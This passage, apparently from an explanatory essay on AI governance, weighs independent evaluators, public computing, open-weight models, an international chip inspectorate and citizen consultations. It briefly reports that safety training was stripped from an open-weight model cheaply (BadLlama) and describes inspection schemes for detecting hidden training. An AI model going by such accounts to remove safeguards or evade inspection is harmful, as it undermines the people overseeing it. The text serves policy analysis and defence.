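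Both companies choose their evaluators, but the evaluators are funded differently. METR says in its *Featured Research* that it takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to models. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

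An evaluator can criticise the company that invited it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI that automates AI research, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR was free to say this because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's fees. But a company that disliked such reviews could invite a different evaluator next time.

There is good evidence that auditors are more honest when the companies they inspect don't hire them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might recheck the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely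 that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of this was due to the source of the money. Checking whether an AI model hides its intentions is also harder than remeasuring a factory's smoke.

A government could copy this system by charging AI developers a fee and assigning evaluators to them. Random assignment from an approved list would make it harder for officials to send a hostile evaluator to a company they disliked.

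None of these evaluators can stop a model. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei thinks a government agency should be able to block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. Without such an agency, an evaluator that finds a serious danger can only publish its findings and hope the developer acts on them.

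### Public computing

A government can also pay for computers and models that no company owns. Researchers, hospitals and small firms then have an alternative to company-owned systems, and a public body decides who may use the machines. *How AI Can Unlock Public Wisdom and Revitalize Democratic Governance* (Sarabi, 2025) gives two American examples. CalCompute, proposed in California, would run open-source AI on public servers, and New York's Empire AI provides universities with computing power for research.

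Two Swiss public universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released a language model called Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, or weights. They published the weights, the training methods and details of the data, so outsiders can examine how they built the model. Most companies that release weights don't publish all of this.

Apertus is small by commercial standards. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of text. The larger Apertus learned from 15 trillion tokens:

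6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

That is about a sixteenth of the amount at which the Illinois law starts to apply. The computers themselves show a similar gap:

| Computer | Who runs it | AI chips, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | University of Bristol, with government money | 5,400 |
| Alps, Switzerland | National supercomputing centre | 10,800 |
| JUPITER, Germany | Jülich research centre, with German and EU money | 24,000 |
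| Colossus, United States, in 2025 | xAI | 200,000 |

Only some of the Alps chips trained Apertus, because other scientists use the machine too. xAI has since built more.

A public model can be useful without being the best. A hospital chatbot that answers questions from approved medical guidance may not need the most capable model, and a decent public alternative would make it easier to refuse a vendor's bad terms. Researchers could also use public computers to check companies' claims without asking those companies for computing power. The main objections are that public computing on this scale can't compete with private companies, and that the governments buy their chips from Nvidia like everyone else.

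But people who rely on public computing depend on the government. The US National Science Foundation runs a pilot programme that gives researchers access to AI computing, some of it donated by Nvidia and Microsoft. In 2025 the foundation cancelled more than a thousand research grants, many because they didn't fit the new administration's priorities. If researchers lost computing time in the same way, they might prefer to pay a company such as Amazon for it.

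### Open-weight models

A developer can't alter or withdraw an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded, so a hospital could test one version of its chatbot and use it for years, until its own staff were ready to change it.

A hospital running its own model would need machines with enough memory. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller Apertus takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good desktop computer. The larger one takes up 140 gigabytes and needs at least two 80-gigabyte data-centre chips. A model with a trillion parameters would take up 2,000 gigabytes and need more hardware than most hospitals would want to run themselves. They could rent the computing instead. They would then depend on a cloud provider again, but they could move the model to a different one.

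Users can also undo changes that a government demanded. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that avoided subjects China censors. Within weeks, the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to discuss them and published the result.

People can remove safety training in the same way. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues did this to one of Meta's open-weight models for less than $200. Nobody can recall the copies either. Meta gave the first version of its Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, but somebody posted it online about a week later. Copies kept circulating even after Meta asked websites to take the files down.

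This objection is much more serious for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon than for one that summarises medical notes. A developer can reduce the risk by attacking its own model before releasing it. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking, and judged that this version did not reach its "High" risk level. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) tested removing texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data. This made it much harder to restore the knowledge through further training on such texts, but the models could still use it when someone put it in the prompt.

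Hackers can steal closed models and users can bypass their safeguards, as defenders of open weights also point out. But a developer can repair a closed model for all its users overnight. If an open model turns out to be dangerous a year after its release, anyone who wants to limit the harm can only ask people to stop using it.

### An international laboratory or inspectorate

Developers can train a model in one country and sell it in another, so some people want an international body to control the most powerful AI. They usually compare this body to CERN, the European physics laboratory, or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

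CERN's member states share the costs of machines that few of them could afford alone. Its founding treaty forbids military work and requires it to publish its results. A CERN for AI could build advanced models jointly owned by its members, with a council of governments deciding what to build. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen mentioned CERN in February 2025 when she announced money for several large AI computing centres. These will provide computing power rather than a single jointly owned model.

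The laboratory would need a lot of money to keep up with the companies. CERN's yearly budget is under $2 billion, a small fraction of what Anthropic alone has committed to pay within twelve months. If the laboratory followed CERN's rule and published everything, including its models' weights, it could not recall a dangerous model.

An inspectorate would cost less, because it would inspect other people's computers instead of buying its own. In May 2023 Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI proposed that a body like the IAEA should eventually inspect the most powerful AI projects. The IAEA checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The closest equivalent to that material in AI is probably specialised chips, since leading models need many thousands of them and few companies can make them.

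In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check what developers train on their chips. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Inspectors would examine some of the chips and check that the snapshots matched the developer's account of its training. Suppose a developer secretly used 1% of its chips for a forbidden model, and each of those chips held evidence of it. Inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. They couldn't examine chips in a building they didn't know about, so Shavit would also track chips from the factory.

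This method could detect forbidden training, but a finished model is much easier to hide than a uranium plant. Developers may also learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips. Inspectors could leak commercial or military secrets. A body that could shut down any data centre in the world would also have great power over people who never elected it.

The leading states would probably not accept such a body soon. A White House official told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, but proposing a forum for cooperation does not mean it would let inspectors into its laboratories. The scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created in 2025 can assess evidence but has no inspection powers.

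The history of nuclear weapons gives some hope that rivals can agree on controls. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. Both later supported IAEA inspections of other countries, and in 1987, after decades of fearing the same war, they agreed to let each other's inspectors into missile sites. Some of the people who build AI already want a way to slow it down together. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for the ability to pace AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

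A treaty also needs enforcement. The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council but can't punish it. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later.

### Asking citizens

Companies have also asked members of the public how AI should behave. In a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, the list of principles Anthropic uses to train its models. Participants voted on statements online and could add their own. They contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

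The organisers looked for statements that people with different opinions could accept. The software divided participants into two groups whose members tended to vote alike, then in effect multiplied the groups' levels of agreement. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72. One with 100% and 40% would score only 0.40, although its average support is 70%. This stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it leaves out the questions that divide people most. For example, participants disagreed about whether AI should put the common good before individual liberty, so the public constitution did not settle that question.

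About half of the ideas in the public constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained one model on each and found that they were about equally good at language and mathematics, and that people rated them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in a test covering nine subjects, including disability and physical appearance. Anthropic didn't put that model in its product, but in 2024 it added one principle from the project, about respecting disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution.

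Other companies have held similar consultations. Sarabi describes an OpenAI-funded project in which 1,500 Americans spent two weeks developing guidelines on how AI should handle subjects such as medical advice and armed conflict. Meta worked with Stanford researchers to consult 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that participants viewed AI more favorably after discussing it, and that the opinions of AI users and non-users moved closer together. The questions were mostly about how chatbots should behave, such as whether they should seem human or have romantic relationships with users. Whoever sets the agenda can leave out other questions, such as whether to release a chatbot at all.

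In August 2025 OpenAI compared its rules for ChatGPT with the preferences of about 1,000 people around the world. It made some changes to the rules as a result and rejected others. Anthropic published a new, much longer constitution for Claude in January 2026, but its staff wrote it, with comments from outside experts.

Agnew writes on the Collective Intelligence Project's blog that the organisation wants to use people's answers in its Global Dialogues to test AI models, including how well a model predicts what different groups would say. These tests could show whose opinions a model gets wrong. But if models became good at such predictions, a company might consult a model it controls instead of asking people.

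AI can make real consultations cheaper too. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI turned participants' written opinions into group statements that the participants preferred to ones written by humans. They also warn that AI summaries may omit essential details or distort what people meant.

In all these projects the public could only advise, and the company decided what to do with the advice. Sarabi calls consultation that doesn't influence decisions "participation-washing". The term would be a little harsh here, because the projects did have some influence.

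A government can give citizens' advice more weight by promising in advance to put it to a vote. In 2004 British Columbia asked 160 citizens to propose a new voting system and promised to hold a referendum on their proposal. The proposal won 57.7% of the vote but needed 60%, so the old system stayed. A legislature could promise to vote on an assembly's rules for AI, and if the rules passed, companies would have to follow them. It would be harder to decide which country's citizens should choose the rules for a chatbot that people use all over the world.

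### Who could inspect, change or stop an AI system

The table shows what each arrangement could do in a form that seems achievable.

| Arrangement | Who can inspect the system | Who can change it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | An auditor, within agreed limits | The developer | The developer, or a regulator with that legal power |
| Public computing | The public body and researchers it admits | The public body | The public body, on its own computers |
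| Open-weight model | Anyone with the skill and equipment | Anyone with a copy | Each user, for their own copy only |
| International inspectorate | Inspectors, where governments admit them | The developer | Governments, if they enforce the rules |
| Citizen input | Nobody new | The developer, with the public's advice | Nobody new |

Some of these arrangements work better together, such as evaluation and open-weight models. If a new version of the hospital's chatbot started giving careless advice about ibuprofen, an evaluator might notice before any patient did, but the warning would be of little use if the hospital had no other model. A hospital with its own copy of an open-weight model could return to the previous version that afternoon. It would also have to notice when its old version was the dangerous one, because the developer could no longer fix the hospital's copy remotely.
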